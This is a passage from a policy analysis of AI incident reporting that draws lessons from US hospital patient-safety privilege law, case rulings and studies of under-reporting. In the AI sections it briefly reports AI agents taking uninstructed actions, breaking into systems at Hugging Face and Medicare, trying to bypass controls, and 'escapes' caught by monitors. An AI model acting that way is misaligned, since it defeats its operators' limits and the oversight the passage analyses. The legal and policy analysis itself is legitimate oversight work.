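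The state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must preserve (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). A lab could file a brief report on time, let the transcripts expire on schedule and hold its discussions by phone, as long as it didn't expect a lawsuit. Data breach lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they already do something close to this, and a faster reporting deadline wouldn't prevent it.

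On December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider, when evaluating a company's compliance program, whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memo imposes no new duties and requires no particular method of keeping records. Under the memo, however, prosecutors should examine whether zero data retention, in which an AI provider stores none of a customer's prompts and outputs, is a reasonable choice.

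The memo makes missing records riskier, since a company that can't reconstruct what its agent did may look as if it had a poor compliance program. It also makes keeping honest records less risky by telling prosecutors that unexpected behavior by an AI system doesn't by itself create criminal liability, that weak controls don't necessarily prove criminal intent, and that they may credit a sensible safety program even if it failed to prevent misconduct. None of this binds a private plaintiff, but it shows that the government can encourage recordkeeping by changing how it treats companies with good records, without limiting who can demand those records.

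The most detailed federal advice is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published in October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI of any kind.) Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, testing whether the monitors work, and collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence after an incident. Three others cover disclosure, first to the affected parties and then to the government and the public.

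The document also asks developers to agree on severity scores in advance, rehearse their response, and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Such a channel would have been useful to Hugging Face. Australia had one, but when OpenAI used it to send a notice about a government break-in, the notice sat among tips from the public for a day and a half.

Its definitions are much broader than those in the state laws. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins were control incidents, and the failed attempts to bypass controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare were at least near misses. The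 voluntary federal definitions therefore cover the events that labs most need to study, which the mandatory state definitions mostly leave out.

A plaintiff's lawyer could still argue that a reasonably careful lab would have followed the government's published practices, even though they are voluntary, much as the owner of the tug *T.J. Hooper* should have had working radios. If judges and juries accept that argument, a lab that kept no evidence would be worse off than one whose records contain many flags. A lab could reply that it was not yet settled what a careful developer does, because the guidance is less than two months old and describes methods in this area as emerging.

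### The EU inquiry

The Hugging Face breach was also an early test of Article 55. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the breach.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the breach. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face intrusion arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. OpenAI has also signed an EU code of practice that sets reporting deadlines, but Constantin notes that they don't cover an event like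 the one on the German wiki.

OpenAI may have reported more than the law required, and it was then investigated. The office may well be right that the report left out too much, in which case a fuller one might have prevented the investigation. But other labs that are unsure whether they have to report something could wrongly conclude that it is safest not to. An American privilege that applied only to private lawsuits would not reassure them, because they would be afraid of the regulator.

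## How does US law protect hospitals' safety reports?

The 2005 law on hospital safety reports created a privilege that is broader than attorney-client privilege in several ways. Courts have disagreed for more than a decade about which records it covers.

### The problem Congress wanted to solve

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a nonprofit that advised the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human*. The report cited studies suggesting that preventable medical errors killed at least 44,000 people a year in American hospitals, and perhaps as many as 98,000. It put the national cost of preventable injuries at $17 billion to $29 billion, according to *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* (Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville, 2024).

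The Institute blamed most of these errors on faulty systems, not reckless individuals. A pharmacy that stocks two drugs in nearly identical vials will eventually mix them up, whoever is on duty. Finding such a flaw requires reports from many people, including reports of near misses. Malpractice suits don't produce such reports, because they deal only with negligent care that caused harm. The Kentucky Supreme Court noted in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) that hospitals' accreditation reviews concentrated on serious injuries.

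The Institute wanted a national reporting system but expected fear of malpractice suits to keep doctors and hospitals from taking part. It therefore recommended that Congress legally protect them in return for sharing information, as the Illinois Appellate Court recounted in *Daley v. Teruel* (2018). Congress did so in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 428 votes to 3, according to *Practical Considerations Arising from the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act* (Mitchell, Lecznar and Anstess).

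### One medication error

Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump to deliver heparin, which prevents blood clots, at ten times the prescribed rate. A colleague notices the error an hour later. The patient bleeds, needs a transfusion and recovers.

The nurse first records the dose, the bleeding and the treatment in the patient's chart. The chart is part of the medical record, which the Act never protects.

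Next, the nurse fills in an event report in the hospital's safety software, writing that the pump gave no warning and that two nurses were doing the work of three. The hospital uses this software to gather information for a patient safety organization (PSO), an outside body that studies such reports. Under the Act, the hospital's process of collecting, managing and analyzing this information is called a "patient safety evaluation system." The report becomes privileged as soon as the hospital collects it for the PSO, so the hospital doesn't need to rush to send it. The software must record the date the information entered the system.

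A quality team then interviews the staff and writes a root cause analysis recommending a pump that can't be set to dangerous rates. The team's deliberations are privileged even if the hospital never sends them to the PSO. According to Faben and colleagues, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wanted hospitals to be able to discuss freely whether an event was worth reporting.

The hospital sends its report to the PSO or gives the PSO access to the relevant part of its system. The PSO can be public or private, but HHS must have listed it, and it has to renew its certification every three years. The Act, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, requires the PSO's main activity to be improving patient safety. The PSO also needs qualified staff and contracts with more than one healthcare provider, and it can't be part of a health insurance company. A hospital or pharmacy chain may create its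 own PSO if it keeps the protected records separate from the rest of the business.

The PSO compares the heparin report with others. One overdose may look like a nurse's slip, but 20 overdoses on the same model of pump suggest a problem with the pump. The PSO sends its advice to the hospital and can warn its other members. It can also remove details that identify people and institutions and contribute the data to a national network of databases. The Act directs HHS to use this network to study trends in medical errors.

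The program is voluntary under federal law, and the Act does not require the hospital to replace the pump. If the hospital ignores the PSO's advice, pressure to fix the problem has to come from elsewhere, such as malpractice suits, state inspectors or the hospital's own staff.

### What the patient's lawyer can still get

The Act's term for a protected record is "patient safety work product." A record can qualify in any of these ways:

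- A healthcare provider prepared it for a PSO and reported it to the PSO, and it could help improve care.
- A PSO developed it for its own safety work, and it could help improve care.
- It reveals the deliberations or analysis of a patient safety evaluation system, or the fact that someone made a report through one.

The Act excludes medical records, billing and discharge information, and any other "original patient or provider record." It also excludes information the hospital collects or keeps separately from its evaluation system. Sending a copy of an ordinary record to a PSO does not make the record privileged.

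If the patient sues over the heparin overdose, the records would probably divide like this:

| Evidence | Can the patient's lawyer get it? |
|---|---|
| The chart entry about the dose and the bleeding | Yes |
| The pump's log and the pharmacy's delivery record | Yes, because they are ordinary operating records |
| The nurse's testimony about what happened that night | Yes |
| A form the hospital filed with the state | The Act doesn't protect it, though a state law might |
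| The nurse's event report | Usually not, but courts disagree if state law requires such a report or the hospital also uses it for something else |
| The quality team's root cause analysis | Usually not |
| The PSO's comparison with other overdoses | No |

So the hospital can't hide the overdose itself by reporting it, but by the time of the lawsuit the nurse may not remember that the pump gave no warning. The lawyer may also not be allowed to ask what the nurse told the quality team. In a 2019 case that Faben and colleagues describe, a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled that a hospital employee didn't have to answer questions about a quality committee's deliberations.

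### How strong is the protection?

The privilege applies to civil, criminal and administrative cases, including disciplinary proceedings against a doctor or nurse. It also blocks requests under freedom of information laws. A state licensing board, like the patient's lawyer, therefore usually can't obtain the nurse's event report.

The hospital can also share the report much more freely than a company can share its lawyer's advice. Capital One lost its argument for privilege partly because about 50 employees had received its investigator's report. HHS's final rule, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), lets a hospital use a protected report for any purpose within its own legal entity, including training and discipline. For example, the hospital can show its nurses the analysis of the heparin overdose. Sending the report to a PSO, an accreditor or an approved researcher does not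 waive the privilege, and neither does an improper leak.

The Act has several exceptions. A judge can allow protected information into a criminal case, but only after examining it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case, and is not reasonably available elsewhere. A prosecutor could use this exception to ask for the report if the nurse had poisoned the patient on purpose, but a malpractice plaintiff could not, however serious the injury. A hospital can also release a report if every provider identified in it agrees.

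Other exceptions lift the duty of confidentiality but not the privilege. For example, the hospital may send a protected report about the pump to the Food and Drug Administration, and a plaintiff still can't demand it. The Act also leaves in place any duty to report problems with medical products to that agency. A PSO whose parent organization includes a company with such duties must agree to disclose protected material to the agency when required, according to HHS's *Understanding Patient Safety Confidentiality*.

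Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable protected material without permission faces a civil fine. The Act set the maximum at $10,000 per violation, and HHS lists an inflation-adjusted maximum of $14,960. A hospital may not fire, demote or otherwise punish a nurse for reporting in good faith, and a nurse who is punished anyway can sue for reinstatement and back pay.

These penalties deter leaks and retaliation. The Act has no comparable penalty for a hospital that reads a warning and does nothing about it.

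### The older peer-review privileges

Long before 2005, hospitals used peer review, in which a committee of doctors evaluates a colleague's treatment of patients or decides whether a doctor may practice at the hospital. Many state laws kept the committees' records out of lawsuits, but the laws' coverage varied widely. Kentucky had a peer-review statute, but its courts held that it didn't apply to malpractice suits, the suits doctors worried about most. The Illinois statute covered only the institutions it listed, which did not include pharmacies.

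A state privilege could also fail in federal court. Federal judges generally apply federal privilege law to claims under federal law, and many refused to recognize a peer-review privilege. In 2007, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, declined to recognize one in a civil rights case. A doctor writing a frank review couldn't know what kind of lawsuit might follow, or in which court, and so couldn't rely on the state privilege.

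Some judges doubted that doctors needed the secrecy. In *Syposs v. United States* (1999), a federal court in New York found no objective evidence that good peer review depended on strict confidentiality. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the court thought doctors and hospitals already had professional and financial reasons to improve their care.

The 2005 Act gave healthcare providers a single federal privilege that applies in all state and federal courts. It protects studies of equipment and staffing as well as judgments about individual doctors, and it covers reports that pass between institutions. The state privileges still exist, and hospitals often claim both. But the federal privilege protects a hospital's records only if they are part of a system for reporting to a PSO, so records of an ordinary committee meeting don't qualify just because doctors discussed safety there.

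### When a record has more than one purpose

A hospital's report about an overdose usually has more than one use. State law may require the hospital to keep incident reports, and the same report may help a manager decide whether to retrain the nurse. The Act doesn't protect information that a hospital keeps "separately" from its evaluation system, but it doesn't make clear whether a document inside the system is protected when it has several uses.

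#### Walgreens and the state regulator

In July 2010, the Illinois agency that regulates pharmacists demanded all incident reports of medication errors involving three Walgreens pharmacists. Walgreens refused. Its pharmacists recorded each error in a company system called STARS, which sent the reports to a patient safety organization (PSO). Walgreens had created the PSO itself, according to Katten's *Illinois Appellate Court Upholds Application of Patient Safety Act to Deny Access*.

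In *Department of Financial & Professional Regulation v. Walgreen Co* (2012), the agency argued that Walgreens might also use the reports for other purposes, in which case they wouldn't be privileged. A Walgreens vice president said in sworn statements that the company had no other incident reports on medication errors and that it sent the STARS reports to the PSO. The agency pointed to personnel records from another lawsuit, including a performance review that noted "a high number of incidents," but the court found that these were about breaches of company policy and weren't incident reports. It accepted the sworn statements as sufficient and ruled for Walgreens.

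Katten, a law firm that had filed a brief in the case, called this the first reported appellate decision of its kind. The decision shows how much the privilege can hinder a regulator. The agency was investigating whether three people it licensed were making dangerous mistakes, and it could not obtain the company's only incident reports on the subject.

#### A nurse's report in Kentucky

Luvetta Goff died after complications during back surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in January 2011. A surgical nurse entered a report into the hospital's safety system the same day. Goff's estate sued the surgeons and asked for the report.

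The hospital created all its incident reports in this system, which automatically sent them to a PSO every 45 days. But Kentucky also required hospitals to keep incident investigation reports, and the hospital apparently kept no separate ones. In *Tibbs*, three of the six justices who heard the case concluded that the nurse's report could not be patient safety work product, because the state required the hospital to collect that information. They told the trial judge to examine the report privately and separate what a state-required report would normally contain from any properly privileged material. A fourth justice agreed only with the result.

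The two dissenters agreed that Goff's estate was entitled to the information, but wanted the estate to get it from the records that Kentucky required. If the hospital hadn't made those records, they thought the estate should demand that it make them. They feared that hospitals would stop participating in the protected system if judges could search it for material that state law made available. Their solution would have protected a nurse who wrote candidly, but the estate would have received a report the hospital wrote years after the death, during a lawsuit.

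#### The 2016 guidance

When HHS wrote its rule in 2008, it rejected concerns that the broad definition would lead to the "stashing away of harmful documents," as Faben and colleagues recount. But its May 2016 guidance described hospitals that appeared to be doing something similar. Some used the protected system as the only place to keep records that regulators required, told the regulators that those records met the requirement, and then refused to disclose them because they were privileged. Others made a required record in the ordinary way, put a copy in the protected system and destroyed the original.

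HHS responded that a record the law requires is an original provider record wherever the hospital keeps it, so the privilege doesn't apply. If the only surviving copy of a required record is in the protected system, that copy isn't privileged either. HHS advised hospitals to keep at least two systems, one for their outside obligations and another for patient safety work product. In 2008, HHS had told hospitals they didn't need duplicate systems, because they could remove a report from the protected system if they found the state required it.

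Kentucky's highest court quoted the guidance at length in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), a suit over a patient's death after surgery, and adopted a compromise. If a hospital proves that it has met its state reporting duties, a judge has no reason to review the contents of its protected system. If it hasn't, the judge can review them privately and release whatever a state-required report would usually contain. This gives the hospital a reason to complete the state-required reports, because it can then keep its more candid analysis from the judge.

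The compromise works less well when nobody can tell whether the ordinary record is complete. In *Daley*, a patient's family sued an Illinois hospital over its treatment of her blood sugar. They complained that the medical records they received contained almost nothing about the most important issues during a period of about seven hours. More than two weeks later, the hospital had written detailed safety reports, which its lawyer swore were prepared "solely" for its PSO. The court upheld the privilege and refused to assume that the hospital had left anything out of the medical record. The family had trouble challenging the lawyer's statement because they couldn't read the reports.

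### The BayCare decision

The most important federal ruling came from an employment discrimination suit, rather than an injured patient's claim for compensation. BayCare, a Florida hospital group, fired the surgeon Tara Loux after she made surgical errors. Loux sued and requested files on other doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs.

BayCare kept these files in a database called rlDatix. When it received a complaint about a doctor's safety, a coordinator opened a "quality file," collected opinions from department heads and recorded any corrective steps. The coordinator also considered whether the matter was serious enough to go to the unit that reported to the PSO. Several teams used the files for risk management and peer review. BayCare reported serious injuries to Florida on separate forms kept outside the database.

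In *Loux v. BayCare Medical Group*, a magistrate judge thought the files were privileged. The district judge disagreed because BayCare didn't keep them solely for the patient safety organization, and he was concerned that Loux couldn't properly pursue her case without them. He ordered BayCare to produce them and refused to reconsider in 2023.

In May 2024, the appeals court overturned the order in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, finding no "sole purpose" requirement in the Act. The court said a judge should instead ask whether each document reflects deliberations or analysis within the reporting system and whether a specific exception applies. A chart in the 2016 guidance described protected information as material prepared "solely" for a PSO, but the court pointed out that the guidance isn't law. It relied on the 2008 rule, which is legally binding and allows a hospital to use protected material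 internally for any purpose.

The court addressed the harm to Loux by saying that any privilege makes some cases harder to prove, and that Congress had already weighed that harm. Loux could still request records that weren't privileged and question the people who decided to fire her. BayCare might also waive the privilege over the files if it cited them to show that the other doctors had better safety records.

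The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back without ruling that everything in the database was privileged. In July 2024, the district judge read the files privately and found them privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

*BayCare* differs less from the Kentucky decisions than it may seem to. BayCare had filed its state reports separately, so the Eleventh Circuit could cite *Clouse* to support its reading. The courts disagree mainly about internal use. In *Daley*, the Illinois court wrote that records created for more than one purpose do not qualify, while the Eleventh Circuit held that a hospital's other uses don't matter if the document meets the Act's definition. Under a similar law for AI labs, a strict sole-purpose test would leave almost no monitoring flags protected, because staff also use them to run and debug their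 agents.

### Rulings since BayCare

Recent state decisions have mostly favored hospitals that can show a careful reporting process. In 2020, a Pennsylvania appeals court refused to protect a nurse anesthetist's event report and a root cause analysis, because the hospital's sworn statement didn't establish that it had prepared the documents for a patient safety organization (PSO) and reported them. Faben and colleagues, who work for a firm that defends hospitals, criticized the court for overlooking the separate protection for deliberations. In July 2025, the same court upheld the privilege in *Boyle v. Main Line Health*. Wilson Elser's *Pennsylvania Appellate Court Latest to Acknowledge PSQIA Privilege* quotes the court's finding that the hospital had produced the documents "solely" through its evaluation system and had reported them to its PSO. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether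 the privilege covers a document with two uses.

Kentucky's Supreme Court considered the issue again in December 2025 in *Baptist Healthcare v. Kitchen*, a case about a patient who fell in a hospital. The court protected the root cause analysis that the hospital had prepared for and sent to a patient safety organization (PSO), according to Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis*. Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports* describes the court as separating routine regulatory reporting from privileged safety work. The dispute in Florida has been more complicated because the state's constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical errors.

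Hospitals still can't be sure that a frank event report will stay private. In another Illinois case, a woman needed 24-hour care after a stroke that a doctor hadn't seen on her first scan. The trial court protected most of the hospital's documents but not its event report, which it called "just a standard incident report," according to *Court should respect privilege tied to Quality Related Event report*, from the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA filed a brief arguing that the event report was privileged.

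A hospital can reduce this uncertainty by writing a plain factual report for the state and a separate analysis for its PSO. That takes extra work, and someone still has to decide where each fact belongs. In the heparin case, the overdose would clearly go in the state report. The nurse's remark about short staffing could go in either document, and if it appears only in the PSO analysis, the patient may never learn of it.

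## Did legal protection make hospitals report more?

Nobody has measured how much the 2005 Act increased reporting. Hospitals' own systems now record a larger share of patient harm than they did just before the Act's reporting program began, but better detection probably explains much of the change. When staff don't report an event, the most common reason is that they didn't think it counted as harm, and legal privilege does little to change that judgment.

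### Why the number of reports is misleading

By the end of 2019, CHPSO, a PSO that is free to members of the California Hospital Association, had gathered over 2.6 million safety reports, 375,472 of them that year. These totals don't show whether the privilege made staff more willing to report, because the number of reports also rises when more hospitals join or more patients get hurt.

Suppose a hospital harms 100 patients in a year and its staff report 14 of the cases. The next year they report 28. The increase could mean that the hospital harmed 100 patients again and staff reported twice the share of cases, or that it became more dangerous, harming 200 patients, and staff reported the same share as before.

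To tell these apart, researchers need another way to find the harm. They usually have nurses and doctors read a random sample of medical records and list every harmful event, then ask the hospital whether its reporting system contains each one. The capture rate is the share of these events that the system contains. Near misses often leave no trace in a patient's chart, so capture rates can't show whether the Act produced more reports of them.

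### How much harm hospitals recorded

The Office of Inspector General (OIG), the internal watchdog at HHS, has twice checked whether hospitals' incident reporting systems captured patient harm. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started with 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. After a first screening, physicians reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 harm events, ranging from temporary harm that needed treatment to death. Not all of them involved a mistake. OIG then described each event to the hospital and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40 (14%).

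Staff were no better at reporting the worst events. The systems contained only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding caused by blood thinners, the same kind of harm as in the heparin example but with a worse outcome.

Classen and colleagues (2011) found an even lower reporting rate in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*. They compared three ways of finding harm among 795 patients at three large US hospitals with established safety programs. Of the 393 harmful events identified, a structured chart review found 354, a screen of billing codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4.

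HHS OIG repeated its exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. This section's details about the second round come from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients who suffered harm | 27% | 25% |
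| Harm events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Captured events the hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Captured events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The dates make this close to a before-and-after test of the Act. Hospitals need a listed PSO to use the federal privilege, and HHS listed the first PSOs in November 2008, one month after the first group of patients went home. By 2018 more than half of hospitals worked with one. The capture rate rose by 21 percentage points over that period, or by more if some of the unclear events were in the hospitals' systems.

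The privilege probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The first study counted events captured by incident reporting systems, while the second also counted those captured by "other surveillance systems". Of the 94 events that hospitals captured in 2018, they found 54% by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time patient monitoring, such as automated alerts. A privilege might make a nurse more willing to describe an error, but it doesn't make automated alerts more sensitive. Hospitals also adopted electronic records during the same decade, and Medicare began to penalize hospitals that failed to report certain infections.

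AI labs already have the kind of automated detection that seems to have helped hospitals. A monitor flags a transcript whether or not any engineer is willing to report a problem. The evidence on hospital staff's willingness to report is therefore more relevant to what engineers write about a flagged transcript than to whether it gets flagged.

The second study also found that hospitals investigated only about a third of the captured events for which OIG had enough information. When they decided not to investigate, they said the harm wasn't preventable, was a known risk of the treatment, or had a cause they already knew and had dealt with.

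### Why staff didn't report

In the first study, OIG asked hospital administrators why each missing report hadn't been filed. The administrators thought staff hadn't recognized 62% of all the events as reportable. Some of these events involved no obvious error or were expected side effects, while others caused harm that was minor or so common that staff had stopped noticing it. Hospitals train staff to report falls, and staff reported every fall in the sample, but they reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters.

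The other missing events, 25% of the total, were of a type that staff usually reported. Administrators suspected that staff had been too busy or had assumed someone else would file the report.

These figures suggest a rough limit on what a privilege could have achieved. If fear of lawsuits had caused every omission in the 25% group, and a perfect privilege had removed that fear, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to only 38%.

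The limit isn't firm, because the explanations came from administrators rather than from the staff who didn't report events. A nurse who feared a lawsuit might tell a manager that the event hadn't seemed important. Hospitals may also have had legal reasons to adopt narrow definitions of harm. OIG warned that some hospitals may have withheld reports from it because of concerns about confidentiality and liability, in which case the true capture rate was higher than 14%.

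The explanations were similar ten years later. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff didn't consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and couldn't distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. About one in six were of a kind the hospital didn't normally record. Hospitals said their systems should have caught only 8% of the missed events.

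OIG's definition of harm helps explain the gap. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), OIG counted any undesirable outcome caused by medical care rather than the patient's disease, whether or not it was preventable. OIG judged that better care would have prevented 43% of the harm in the 2018 sample. A hospital that asks its staff to report mistakes will therefore miss many of the events OIG counted, even if the staff are completely honest.

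Researchers have also asked staff why they don't report incidents. In *Reasons for not reporting adverse incidents* (1999), Vincent and colleagues surveyed midwives and obstetricians at two English maternity units. The main reasons staff gave were fear that junior colleagues would be blamed, a heavy workload, and a belief that the particular case didn't deserve a report. In *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006), Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals. The most common barrier for both groups was never hearing what happened after they filed a report. About 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses agreed that this put them off.

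Many doctors also don't know how the reporting system works. In *Reporting Medical Errors to Improve Patient Safety* (2008), Kaldjian and colleagues surveyed 338 doctors at American teaching hospitals and found that only 55% knew how to report an error and only 40% knew which errors to report. Most said they would report an error that harmed a patient, but far fewer had ever done so.

Fear matters in these surveys, but it is often fear of a manager or colleague, which keeping a report out of court wouldn't remove. The 2005 Act's ban on retaliation helps, but hospitals can still use protected reports for internal discipline, so a nurse can't be sure that a report will have no consequences at work.

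### Fear of lawsuits and the actual risk

A privilege can encourage reporting only if it makes people less afraid, but doctors' fear of lawsuits responds weakly to the law. In *Physicians' Fears Of Malpractice Lawsuits Are Not Assuaged By Tort Reforms* (2010), Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues compared doctors' worry about lawsuits with objective measures of the risk in their states, such as malpractice insurance prices. Doctors were very worried even in states where the risk was low. They were only modestly less worried in states that had passed common legal reforms, such as caps on damages.

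Supporters of a privilege could reply that exaggerated fear still keeps people silent. That is true, but the legal rule might then have to be very simple and well known before it changed anyone's behavior, and the hospital privilege is neither. The study also asked about malpractice in general, and a doctor who worries about being sued may not connect that worry with an incident report.

Doctors' fears may not be the main obstacle to reporting. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in OIG's first study, and plaintiffs are more likely to sue the hospital or the doctor than an individual nurse. A hospital's lawyers could still discourage nurses from writing things down, as breach lawyers have done with forensic investigators. But the administrators OIG interviewed said they encouraged staff to report all harm, and even circumstances that could lead to harm.

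### Which hospitals used the new protection

Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its investigative agency, to report on the Act's effectiveness by February 2010. That was too early, because the HHS rule implementing the Act had taken effect only in January 2009. For its report, *Patient Safety Act* (2010), GAO interviewed 17 of the 65 PSOs that HHS had listed by July 2009. Only four of the 17 had contracts with healthcare providers, and only three had begun to receive safety data. GAO concluded that it couldn't assess whether the law had encouraged reporting.

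By 2018 many more hospitals were taking part. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals, of which 474 responded. It found that 59% worked with a PSO, most of them for five years or less. Asked why they had joined, 83% of these hospitals called the legal protections very important, 87% said the same about learning from the PSO's analysis, and 94% about improving safety.

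This survey is the best evidence that the privilege changed what hospitals did. At least some of the hospitals that called it very important probably joined because of it. But a hospital that has just gained legal protection has little reason to call it unimportant, and hospitals weren't asked whether they would have joined without it. Joining also doesn't necessarily mean that a hospital's staff write more reports, since the hospital could send its PSO the same reports it had always collected and gain a privilege over them.

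Nearly all members found working with a PSO valuable, 80% said the feedback had helped prevent later events, and 63% believed it had measurably improved safety. One hospital said it had found and dealt with a malfunctioning medical device after its PSO warned members about it. OIG didn't verify these answers, and the national harm rate fell only from 27% to 25% over ten years, which suggests the overall benefit was small.

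Many of the hospitals that stayed out did so for practical reasons. OIG let them name several factors, and each share below includes every hospital that considered that factor important or relevant.

| Reason for not working with a PSO | Share of non-participating hospitals |
|---|---|
| It duplicates other safety work | 97% |
| Workload | 87% |
| Uncertainty about the legal protections | Nearly 75% |
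| Lack of value | 67% |
| Unfamiliarity with the program | 61% |

Uncertainty about the law was also a challenge for about a quarter of the hospitals that had joined a PSO, and 57% had trouble working out which records were protected. Of the 56 PSOs that worked with hospitals, 48 said their members' concerns about the protections created difficulties. One reported that some hospitals in Florida, where courts had limited the privilege, were withholding safety information from it.

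The Florida hospitals seem to have shared less when they trusted the privilege less, which fits the theory behind the Act. But one PSO's account doesn't show how much less they shared, or whether their staff stopped writing reports internally or the hospitals just kept those reports to themselves.

Some staff used the protection to talk about errors instead of submitting written reports. PSOs hold confidential meetings called "safe tables", where people from different hospitals discuss what went wrong. One PSO said its membership had quadrupled since it began offering them. It explained that providers hesitate to submit reports, but "they will talk in a protected environment." A privilege may therefore improve learning in ways that a count of reports would not measure. An equivalent for AI would be a meeting where engineers from rival labs describe their agents' escapes without creating evidence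 for a plaintiff.

In *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), HHS OIG looked at the program again and concluded that it had "fallen short" of Congress's national goals. Some interviewees said the protections had encouraged hospitals to join, while others said providers were still reluctant to report because they mistrusted the protections. These findings come from interviews with only five PSOs, four hospitals and a handful of experts, but they match those of the larger survey six years earlier.

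The national network of databases is the most disappointing part of the program. It received 200,110 event reports in 2022, while one PSO told OIG that it alone collects 500,000 a year. Only 3 of the 44 PSOs that said they worked with hospitals contributed that year. PSOs gain little by contributing, and many collect their data in a format that the network doesn't accept. Some hospitals also fear that HHS will use the reports to punish them, even though the reports are legally confidential and a contractor removes identifying details before the data reach the network.

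### What happened when states required reports

A legislature can also order hospitals to report. OIG found that 35 of the 293 harm events in its first sample met state rules for mandatory reporting, but hospitals had reported only 3 events to the states. OIG thought the main problem was that hospitals didn't know about the events, according to *Few adverse events reported to state systems*.

The second sample suggests that failing to notice harm only partly explains why hospitals report so little. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) looked only at the 94 events that hospitals had captured. State or Medicare rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, and they reported 5. They reported 4 of the 9 infections they had to report to Medicare, but only 1 of the 8 events they had to report to states. Two of the seven events they didn't report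 to states contributed to a patient's death.

Some hospitals had misunderstood the rules. One didn't report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but OIG's physicians found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. Others couldn't determine whether they had reported an event. OIG didn't identify fear of lawsuits as a cause. The rates are imprecise because they are based on only 15 events, but they are a reason not to assume that companies will report problems just because they are required to.

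Pennsylvania's 2002 malpractice reform law, known as MCARE, requires hospitals to report serious events and incidents that could have injured a patient but didn't. The reports are confidential, and the law generally keeps them out of lawsuits. However, the hospital must tell the patient in writing about a serious event within seven days. Facilities now file more than 250,000 reports a year, and over nine in ten describe incidents without serious harm.

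Pennsylvania's hospitals report near misses in large numbers. But the law created the duty to report and the legal protection together, so we can't tell from the total which one led hospitals to report. Hospitals also disagreed for years about what counted as a serious event, and in 2014 the state issued guidance to make their decisions more consistent.

### Denmark and England

Denmark's patient safety law took effect in January 2004. It required hospital staff to report harmful events to a national system and kept the reports confidential. Under the law, a report could not lead to discipline by the employer, action by the health authorities or a criminal penalty against the person who filed it. Staff filed almost 6,000 reports in the first year. A decade later the system received well over 100,000 a year, but by then it also covered family doctors, pharmacies and municipal care, and accepted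 reports from patients.

Denmark, which supporters of legal protection often cite, shows that a protected system can attract many reports. But as in Pennsylvania, the protection was introduced together with a duty to report. Denmark had also compensated injured patients without requiring proof of negligence since the 1990s, so its doctors already had less to fear from lawsuits. Its promise that a report would not lead to discipline addresses the fear of blame found in the staff surveys, and is closer to a safe harbor for staff than to an American privilege.

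England built a large reporting system without a general privilege for incident reports. Since a 1979 ruling about a railway accident, an English company or hospital has been able to withhold an accident report from a plaintiff only if it wrote the report mainly to prepare for litigation. Routine incident reports seldom qualify. The National Health Service (NHS) launched its national reporting system in 2003, and by the late 2010s it was receiving about 2 million reports a year. That is more per resident than in Pennsylvania, although the English system also covers mental health and community care.

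English hospitals can file many reports and still miss most harm. Sari and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, reviewed 1,006 admissions to a large hospital. The hospital's reporting system had detected 17% of the safety incidents they found, including those that caused no harm. It had detected only six of the 110 admissions in which a patient was harmed, or about 5%.

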